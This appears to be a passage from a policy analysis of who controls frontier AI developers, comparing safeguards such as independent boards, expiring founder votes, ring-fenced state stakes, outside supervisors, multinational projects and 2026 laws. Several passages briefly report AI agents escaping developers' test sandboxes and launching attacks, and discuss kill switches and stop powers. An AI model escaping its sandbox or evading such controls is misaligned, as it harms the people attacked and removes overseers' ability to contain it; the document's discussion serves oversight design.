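### Undoing a state's decision

#### Elections

Voters can remove a government without its consent, but shareholders cannot do the same to Musk or Zuckerberg. But an American president serves four years, so voters must wait two years on average to respond to a bad decision made at a random point in the term. Voters also choose between whole programmes, and few will base their vote on the release of one AI model.

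A new government can change policy within hours, and it can reverse its predecessor's safeguards as easily as its mistakes. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Donald Trump cancelled the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

Leaders in a one-party state can change course just as abruptly, but only when they want to. China kept strict Covid controls for almost three years and dropped most of them in December 2022, within weeks of street protests in several cities. The protests may have contributed to the decision, but economic damage and the spread of the virus were also reasons to drop the controls, and the leaders never had to explain which reason had persuaded them.

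#### Secrecy and immunity

People cannot ask to reverse a decision they have not heard about, so the time needed to undo it includes the time needed to discover it, which for the Green Run was more than 36 years. A private developer can also keep secrets, but unlike a state, it cannot classify them or prosecute an employee under espionage laws for passing them on.

A state can also refuse to be sued. In the 1950s, American nuclear tests in Nevada spread radioactive dust over nearby towns, and people who later developed cancer sued the government. A judge awarded damages to some of them in 1984. An appeals court reversed this in 1987, holding that the law protects officials' policy choices from such claims even when those choices are negligent. Congress created a compensation scheme in 1990, more than three decades after most of the fallout. People harmed by an AI model could at least sue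 if OpenAI had built it, but they could meet the same obstacle if a state laboratory had.

#### Britain's bank stake

In October 2008 the British government rescued Royal Bank of Scotland, now NatWest, with only days to act. By the end of 2009 it had put in £45.5 billion and owned about 84% of the bank. It intended to sell its stake when conditions allowed.

The British government sold its first shares in Royal Bank of Scotland in August 2015 for 330 pence each, 34% less than the average of about 502 pence it had paid. By the time it sold the last in May 2025, it had recovered about £35 billion from sales, dividends and fees. That was £10.5 billion, or 23%, less than it had put in, not counting interest on the money it had borrowed.

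The government was slow to sell mainly because offering a very large block of shares at once drives down the price, and because ministers were reluctant to announce a loss. No law prevented a quicker sale. Britain had five general elections and seven prime ministers during those sixteen and a half years, and none of them ended the arrangement quickly.

The stake also shows that a government's promise to keep its distance from a company may mean little. The government had set up a separate company to manage its shares and left the directors to run the bank. In July 2023 the bank's chief executive, Alison Rose, admitted that she had discussed a politician's account with a journalist. The board announced that it still had confidence in her, but ministers made it known that they did not. She resigned within hours, without the state casting a vote with its shares, which were then about 39% of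 the total.

An AI stake on Sanders's scale would be far harder to sell. At $200 billion a year, selling a $7 trillion holding would take 35 years. The government could give the shares to citizens instead, which would be faster but would raise no money. A legislature that creates a public stake should therefore decide at the start who may order its sale and by when.

### The completed sheets

Neither the American nor the Chinese government runs a frontier AI developer, so the first sheet scores the power to restrict an AI company's business by order, a power both governments have used.

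| Question | Democracy: the American ban on Claude in defence work | One-party state: the Chinese order against the Manus deal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides? | 2: Hegseth, by a signed determination | 1: the planning agency, though any part the party's leaders played is not public |
| Who must be told? | 1: the supplier, but only afterwards when officials find the matter urgent | 0: no known duty to tell an outside body |
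| Who can question? | 2: courts and Congress | 0: only the state and the party |
| Who can stop? | 2: courts, which set aside one of the two designations | 0: only the state and the party |
| Who can remove the controller? | 2: voters every four years, or Congress | 0: only the party's leaders |
| What happened the last time someone tried? | 1: one court agreed with Anthropic, but another gave reasons for keeping the ban | Untested: no public legal challenge is known |

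A secret state laboratory in a democracy would get lower scores than those in the first column, because judges, legislators and voters can use their powers only over what they know about. The reversibility sheet covers the two orders and the bank stake.

| Question | Ban on Claude | Order against the Manus deal | Britain's bank stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, though the military has replaced much of its software | In principle, but Manus has new investors | Yes, by selling |
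| Who can order it? | The Defense Department or a court | The Chinese government | The Treasury |
| How fast? | About six months for one designation, with the other still in force | Unknown | More than sixteen years |
| At what cost to the controller? | Embarrassment | Loss of face, and of a deterrent to similar deals | About £10.5 billion |
| Has anyone done it? | Partly, through a court | No | Yes, in 2025 |

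## Choosing safeguards for each kind of controller

A safeguard has to bind whoever controls the developer. An expiry date on extra votes would change nothing at OpenAI, where a foundation's right to appoint directors matters more than anyone's shares. Elon Musk could replace any independent directors added at SpaceX, so adding them would change little. Because the controller often has to consent to a safeguard, an assessor should find out who must agree to each one. The assessor should also decide beforehand what evidence would show that it had failed.

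### Giving a board real independence

A board with the formal power to dismiss the chief executive may be unable to use it in practice, especially if the chief executive chose the directors. It helps if an outside body appoints most of the directors. Founders and early investors can agree to this before the company goes public, and a public authority can occasionally insist on it, as two attorneys general did when they kept OpenAI's foundation in charge of appointments.

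Directors who are independent of the chief executive may still give in to outside pressure. Nvidia's directors, for example, needed protection from the government as well as from Jensen Huang, the chip maker's head. Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, when the board was reportedly preparing to remove him, and five days later the directors said they did not intend to bring him back. By 23 November they had reinstated him, after President Donald Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed them to do so, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

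A public charter lets outsiders check who holds each power and who must consent to a change. The charter should include any private agreement that could override it, such as the unpublished one behind Anthropic's trust.

Employees also need a safe way to object to decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a developer record each objection before making the decision, and that only an outside supervisor see the objector's name. The objector's pay and promotion should not depend on the decision going ahead.

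| Remedy | Who must agree | How it could fail | What would show the failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independently appointed directors | Existing owners, or an authority with a legal claim | Appointers choose friends or leave seats empty | A long vacancy, or no recorded vote against managers |
| Public charter | Directors and shareholders | A private agreement overrides it | Managers refuse to publish the agreement |
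| Protected dissent | The board | Managers record objections after deciding | Objections dated after the decision, or challengers who soon leave |
| Outside supervisor with stop authority | The developer by contract, or a legislature | The developer controls its pay or access | A growing list of things it may not see |

#### From evaluators to supervisors

The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September 2026 could look and report but not stop anything. Anthropic cited bank supervision as a model, but bank supervisors can also freeze a product, block a dividend or make a bank raise more capital.

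Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a supervisor with similar powers. All participating laboratories would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would pay the supervisors from it. A concern would go first to a named senior manager, then to the board and finally to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. The person with the authority to order a stop would not report to the chief executive and could halt a training run above a stated amount of computing power, the release of a model above a stated level of capability, or the use of autonomous agents outside a sandbox (an isolated test environment).

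That list might not have covered the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI intended its agents to stay in the sandbox, so nobody would have asked the supervisor for permission to let them out. The list should also include tests of dangerous abilities, even when the developer believes those tests are isolated.

The supervisor could begin work under a contract, without waiting for a new law. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks ran a clearing house that examined its members and could suspend or expel them. Expulsion was a serious threat because banks needed the clearing house to settle payments. An AI developer would lose much less by leaving a supervision scheme, unless its cloud providers, insurers or customers refused to deal with unsupervised developers. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that contracts will bind only willing developers and that lasting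 supervision needs a law.

A supervisor can also make mistakes or grow too close to the developer. To limit the danger of mistakes, the proposal would include a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend, and a fast right of appeal. To limit the danger of closeness, it suggests a waiting period before supervisors may work for a laboratory, and a record of each time they chose not to act.

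Developers would also publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. If building times fell from twelve months to three while checks still took four, each new model could arrive before anyone had finished checking the previous one. The comparison would show that the supervisor was falling behind, though it would not prove that a model was safe or dangerous.

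### Limiting one person's control

A founder's extra votes can expire on a set date, when the founder's stake falls below a set level, or when the founder dies or leaves. At the software company Twilio, they expired on a set date in June 2023, seven years after the company listed. Activist investors then pressed for changes, and the co-founder Jeff Lawson stepped down as chief executive in January 2024. The expiry made him removable, but those investors wanted a higher share price, and investors in an AI developer might pursue one at the expense of safety.

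A minimum stake limits how much of their holding a controller can sell while keeping control. Meta's paused share plan, for example, would let Mark Zuckerberg sell half of his 13% stake without losing votes. If his extra votes lapsed below a 10% stake, he could not sell that much and keep his voting majority.

The founder must usually consent to either kind of expiry, so the best time to insist on one is before the company lists. A stock exchange or its regulator can also require every company to adopt one, but founders may then list elsewhere. In December 2021 Britain's financial regulator began admitting companies with extra-vote shares to its top listing category for up to five years. It dropped the time limit for founders in July 2024 to attract more listings.

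Setting a fixed date for ending a founder's voting control may tempt him to push through an irreversible decision, such as publishing a model's weights, while he still can. Reducing his votes a little each year avoids a single deadline, though he may still rush such a decision before he loses his majority.

Hong Kong's stock exchange has had a stricter rule on succession since 2018. A founder's extra votes end if he dies, leaves the board, becomes incapacitated or no longer meets the exchange's standards for a director. His heirs can inherit the shares but not the extra votes. The company then needs a successor whom its staff will accept, or control could pass suddenly to investors who have never exercised it.

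A charter cannot waive duties that a controller owes to a regulator. SpaceX can make its shareholders give up class actions because buying the shares means accepting the company's rules, but people outside the company have not agreed to those rules. Such duties can extend to who may own or run a company. In Britain, anyone who wants to own 10% or more of a bank or become one of its senior managers needs the regulator's approval. In 2023, the regulator decided to ban Jes Staley, a former head of Barclays, from senior posts in finance because he had approved a misleading letter to the regulator. A tribunal upheld the ban in 2025.

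| Remedy | Who must agree | How it could fail | What would show the failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expiring votes | The founder before listing, or an exchange for all companies | The founder extends them or issues new non-voting shares | A change to the charter shortly before the deadline |
| Succession rule | The same | Extra votes pass to a family trust | No named successor, or one whom nobody independent has assessed |
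| Approval of controllers and managers | A legislature | A banned founder rules through a loyal replacement | The replacement never disagrees with him |

Only the last remedy in the table can remove a founder from management while he still has most of the votes. It also gives the regulator great power over people, so a founder who loses his post should be able to appeal to a court.

### Keeping a state owner at a distance

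A state can collect money from an AI developer without acquiring control if a separate fund holds shares that carry no votes. The shares should gain ordinary votes when the fund sells them, because buyers would pay less for shares without votes. Amazon's shares in Anthropic would generally gain votes this way if sold.

The law has to protect the fund from future governments as well as the current one. Canada's national pension fund, CPP Investments, keeps its money separate from the government's budget. Major changes to its governing law need the consent of two-thirds of the provinces, representing two-thirds of the population. A government can still pressure a fund in private, as British ministers did at NatWest without casting a vote. The fund and the developer should therefore publish every contact with ministers about the company.

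The minister responsible for the fund should not also be in charge of the regulator. A levy on all developers could pay for the regulator, so that its budget would not depend on dividends from one of them. The regulator might still favour the state's company. An assessor could look for this by comparing how often and how quickly the regulator acts against each developer.

Legislators need their own technical staff and access to secret programmes. But even well-informed legislators can side with the body they oversee. The joint committee that Congress set up to oversee atomic energy became one of the nuclear industry's strongest supporters, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

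A fixed end date makes a government justify its control again, but only if that control lapses when nobody acts. Even then, renewal can become routine. Congress set an end date for a major foreign surveillance power in 2008, then renewed the power in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

| Remedy | Who must agree | How it could fail | What would show the failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ring-fenced fund without votes | A legislature and the developer | Ministers give informal orders | Undisclosed meetings before major decisions |
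| Separate regulator | A legislature | The regulator protects the value of the state's shares | Rivals receive penalties for conduct it tolerates at the state's company |
| Legislative oversight | A legislature | Members promote the programme or lack access | Members learn of incidents from the press |
| Fixed end date | A legislature | Routine renewal | An extension without a hearing or new evidence |

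All four depend on the legislature, so they offer little protection in a one-party state. They are also weak in a democracy if one party controls both branches and does not want to embarrass its leader.

### Bostrom's open global investment

Larger designs try to prevent any one person or country from controlling the most advanced AI. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposed that one or more listed companies develop AGI, with governments regulating them and people around the world buying their shares. Foreign governments could also buy shares, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies or force foreigners to sell.

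Bostrom argues that this would spread ownership more widely than an American state project, and uses the Gini coefficient to compare them. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. If a fraction *f* of the world's people share a project equally and everyone else has nothing, the coefficient is

1 − *f*.

Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so an American project would have a global Gini coefficient of about 0.96 even if every citizen had an equal stake. Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is between 0.90 and 0.92. Nobody has measured this directly, so he starts from about 0.89 for all wealth and adjusts upwards because financial assets are more concentrated. In the United States, for example, the richest 1% own 54% of listed shares but about 35% of total wealth.

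The obvious objection to share ownership is that a billionaire can buy a great deal of influence while someone with no savings gets no say. Bostrom accepts that this is unfair but argues that a poor person in Kenya would have no stake in an American state project either. Charities, pension funds and governments could also buy shares for people who cannot afford them.

That reply works better for a Kenyan than for a poor American. The American would lose an equal stake in the state project and might get nothing in return. Bostrom's comparison is therefore fair if everyone in the world counts equally, but it doesn't show that open investment would be more equal within the host country.

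Bostrom's figures also measure holdings, but control can be much more concentrated. One version of the model has three classes of shares, with one, ten and 1,000 votes each. Bostrom offers these numbers only as an illustration and would prefer votes to be widely spread. But if a founder held all the 1,000-vote shares and everyone else had one vote per share, the founder would have half the votes with 1/1,001 of the equity, or about 0.1%, even if millions of people owned the rest.

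Bostrom wants influential people to own shares because they would then resist a government that tried to seize the company. The same people might also resist a safety order that lowered the share price. He would let the host government keep its power to block a product or halt development, but this safeguard is weaker if politicians who own shares are unwilling to use it. An assessor should prefer that these politicians hold their shares through funds they do not manage, or take no part in such decisions.

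### A multinational project with an end date

The philosopher William MacAskill would give control to a group of governments. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out his proposal, which he thinks is probably desirable but almost certainly wrong in its details. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Private companies would develop the AI under contract, and members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project.

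The United States would receive 52% of the equity, and the eight other founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that followed the rules, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. Companies could own shares but not vote.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Releasing a model, publishing its weights or setting its aims would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

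The second condition is essential because the first may not restrain the United States. If companies bought the whole 23% and votes were proportional to equity, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the votes, just over two-thirds. The proposal also requires the founders' consent, but the draft treaty attached to it requires only two-thirds of the votes. A country thinking of joining should insist that the treaty either include both conditions or fix the American share of the votes at 52%.

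The founders would have other protections. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and every founder's leaders would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that the United States could not take everything once AGI existed.

If any one founder could use the switches alone, mistakes and threats would become more likely. Suppose each of the nine had an independent 5% chance of wrongly stopping the data centres in a given year. The chance that at least one would do so is

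1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 37%.

Bostrom suggests a different rule for foreign governments that fear an American seizure. The data centres would keep running unless a set share of governments, such as two-thirds, withdrew consent. This would prevent most shutdowns over false alarms but would delay a shutdown in an emergency. The project could combine the two rules by letting any founder stop the system for a day and requiring six to extend the stop.

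MacAskill intends the arrangement to be temporary. Members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. The draft treaty sets no penalty or default if they fail to agree, so the United States could delay and keep its majority. The deadline would be more effective if the American share of votes fell automatically from 52% to, say, 40% when it passed.

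The project would also be a near-monopoly, with the dangers of having no outside rival. MacAskill hesitates mainly because it would be an unusual form of government, might become bureaucratic and would concentrate power. Private development under good regulation might therefore be better. His proposal mainly addresses the weakness of a project that one head of state controls, and it does so only if other governments are willing to use their vetoes against their most powerful ally.

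### Whether the laws bind every owner

A law that covers anyone who trains or sells a powerful model applies regardless of who owns the developer. The rules and proposals of 2026 differ in how close they come to such a law.

| Measure | Owners it reaches | Who could halt a model | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | All who offer models in the EU, including public bodies, but not for purely military use | The European Commission, within the EU | In force, with requests for information under way |
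| Audit laws in Illinois and California | Private developers | Nobody through an audit alone | Federal bills could override them |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Only the companies themselves | First deadline on 31 December |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The largest developers | A federal judge | A private draft when last reported in November |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers above a computing threshold | The commerce secretary | In Congress, under revision |

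#### The European Union

Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documents and publish a summary of their training data (The Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, whether a board or a founder controlled it.

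The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the agents that had escaped from their tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that developers had reported incidents as the law requires but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* reports, citing Bloomberg's sources, that the Commission may open formal investigations in December or January.

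The law has exemptions for research, which may cover the summer's attacks because they began in internal tests. Bloomberg's sources think the Commission could still treat the attacks as a failure to assess risk. Even if that argument succeeds, the Commission cannot halt a training run in California, though it can keep a model out of Europe.

#### American states and the White House

California's main frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It also protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Outside audits like those provided for in the Illinois and California laws can expose a false safety report, but auditors have no power to stop a release. A US state generally cannot regulate the federal government's own activities without Congress's consent,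 so if the federal government nationalised a developer in San Francisco, California might lose most of its authority over the company.

The White House accord of 29 September has no enforcement mechanism. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists four layers of control: monitoring of the models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to make managers fix problems. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the six companies agreed on 3 December to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year. Their board committees aim to meet by 31 January 2027.

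A board committee is most useful when nobody can easily replace its members. Musk could remove any member of a SpaceX committee, so the company could meet every deadline without giving anyone the power to overrule him.

#### Two federal bills

Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only when it foreseeably threatened imminent and very serious harm, meaning over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people dead or badly injured. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for the order, and that no other agency could suspend a model. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report such a risk. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the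 payment did not depend on the result, but a developer that chose its own evaluator could still avoid strict ones.

The bill is modelled on a framework that covers only developers of very large models, and only if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. It was still a private draft in early November, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

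This bill would have helped Anthropic in June, when a single letter forced it to withdraw Claude Fable 5, because a judge would have asked for evidence first. That is a real improvement in accountability, although it also suits Anthropic. But the threshold makes it difficult to order a stop, because the government would have to show a danger of that size before the harm occurred, often with evidence that the developer holds.

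The rival FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This would be faster but would again leave the decision to one official.

The better choice depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous and on what each day costs. Let *d* be the probability that it is dangerous, *h* the daily harm if it is and stays available, and *c* the daily cost of suspending it if it is safe. Suspending it before the hearing is better when

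*dh* > (1 − *d*)*c*.

If *h* is $50 million and *c* is $30 million, *d* must exceed 37.5%. If the harm *h* could reach $500 million a day, *d* need only exceed about 5.7%. A law could let the secretary suspend a model immediately but have the order lapse after ten days unless a judge extended it. A dangerous model would then be unavailable while the judge read the evidence, and a mistaken official could not keep a safe one off the market for long.

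The FRONTIER Act covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. As introduced in July, it would have stopped states from adding new duties on audits and incident reports. On 19 November, its co-author Lori Trahan published an outline that would allow stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her Republican co-author had not accepted the changes by 1 December. Democrats will have majorities in both houses in January, but overriding a Trump veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

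### A founder's company takes a 20% state stake

Suppose the founder of a developer called Alder owns 15% of the equity in shares with ten votes each, and other investors own the remaining 85% in shares with one vote each. The government offers Alder publicly funded computing power in return for new shares equal to 20% of the enlarged company. The founder's stake falls to 12% and the other investors' to 68%.

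| Voting arrangement | Founder | State | Other investors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the deal | 63.8% | 0% | 36.2% |
| State has one vote a share, founder has ten | 57.7% | 9.6% | 32.7% |
| State has one vote a share, founder has one | 12% | 20% | 68% |
| State has no votes, founder has ten | 63.8% | 0% | 36.2% |
| State has no votes, founder has one | 15% | 0% | 85% |

Voting shares would give the state little power at first, because the founder could still outvote everyone. But if his extra votes later expired, the state would become a very large voter, perhaps the largest, and a remedy for founder control would have increased state control. The legislature should therefore put the shares in a separate fund that cannot vote them.

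The founder needs the computing power, so the government should make an expiry rule part of the deal. Each of his shares could lose one vote a year. He would still have 51.4% of the votes at six votes a share but 46.9% at five, so he would lose his majority after five years. If only 80% of the other investors' shares voted, he could keep winning for another year.

A state official might also be able to control Alder without any votes, by threatening to cut off its computing power. The supply contract should require six months' notice before any cutoff, except for listed reasons such as non-payment or a court order.

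Alder should also accept a supervisor who can halt dangerous tests, large training runs and releases. A levy on every developer would pay for the supervisor, and a regulator outside the ministry that runs the fund would hear appeals. If Alder cancelled the arrangement, it would lose its licence to train frontier models. This condition would have to be set in law, because otherwise the founder could withdraw from the contract when he most objected to it.

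In the second year, when Alder is worth $100 billion, the supervisor finds that a new model can break into hospital computers and halts its release for ten days. Alder's shares fall by a tenth, so the state's $20 billion stake loses $2 billion, and the finance minister calls the regulator. The regulator publishes a record of the call, examines the evidence and extends the halt until Alder has fixed the fault. If the regulator instead lifted the halt without giving reasons, or the call became public only through a leak, the separation between owner and regulator would have failed.

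From the sixth year, the fund sells 2% of the company's shares each year, and it must finish by the end of the fifteenth year. Each share gains a vote when the fund sells it. A new government could keep the stake by changing the law, but it would have to do so openly in the legislature.

None of these dates would help if the founder published the weights of a dangerous model in the first year, while he still had his majority. The agreement should require both the board and the supervisor to consent before any weights leave Alder's machines, and it should take effect before the government delivers the first chips.
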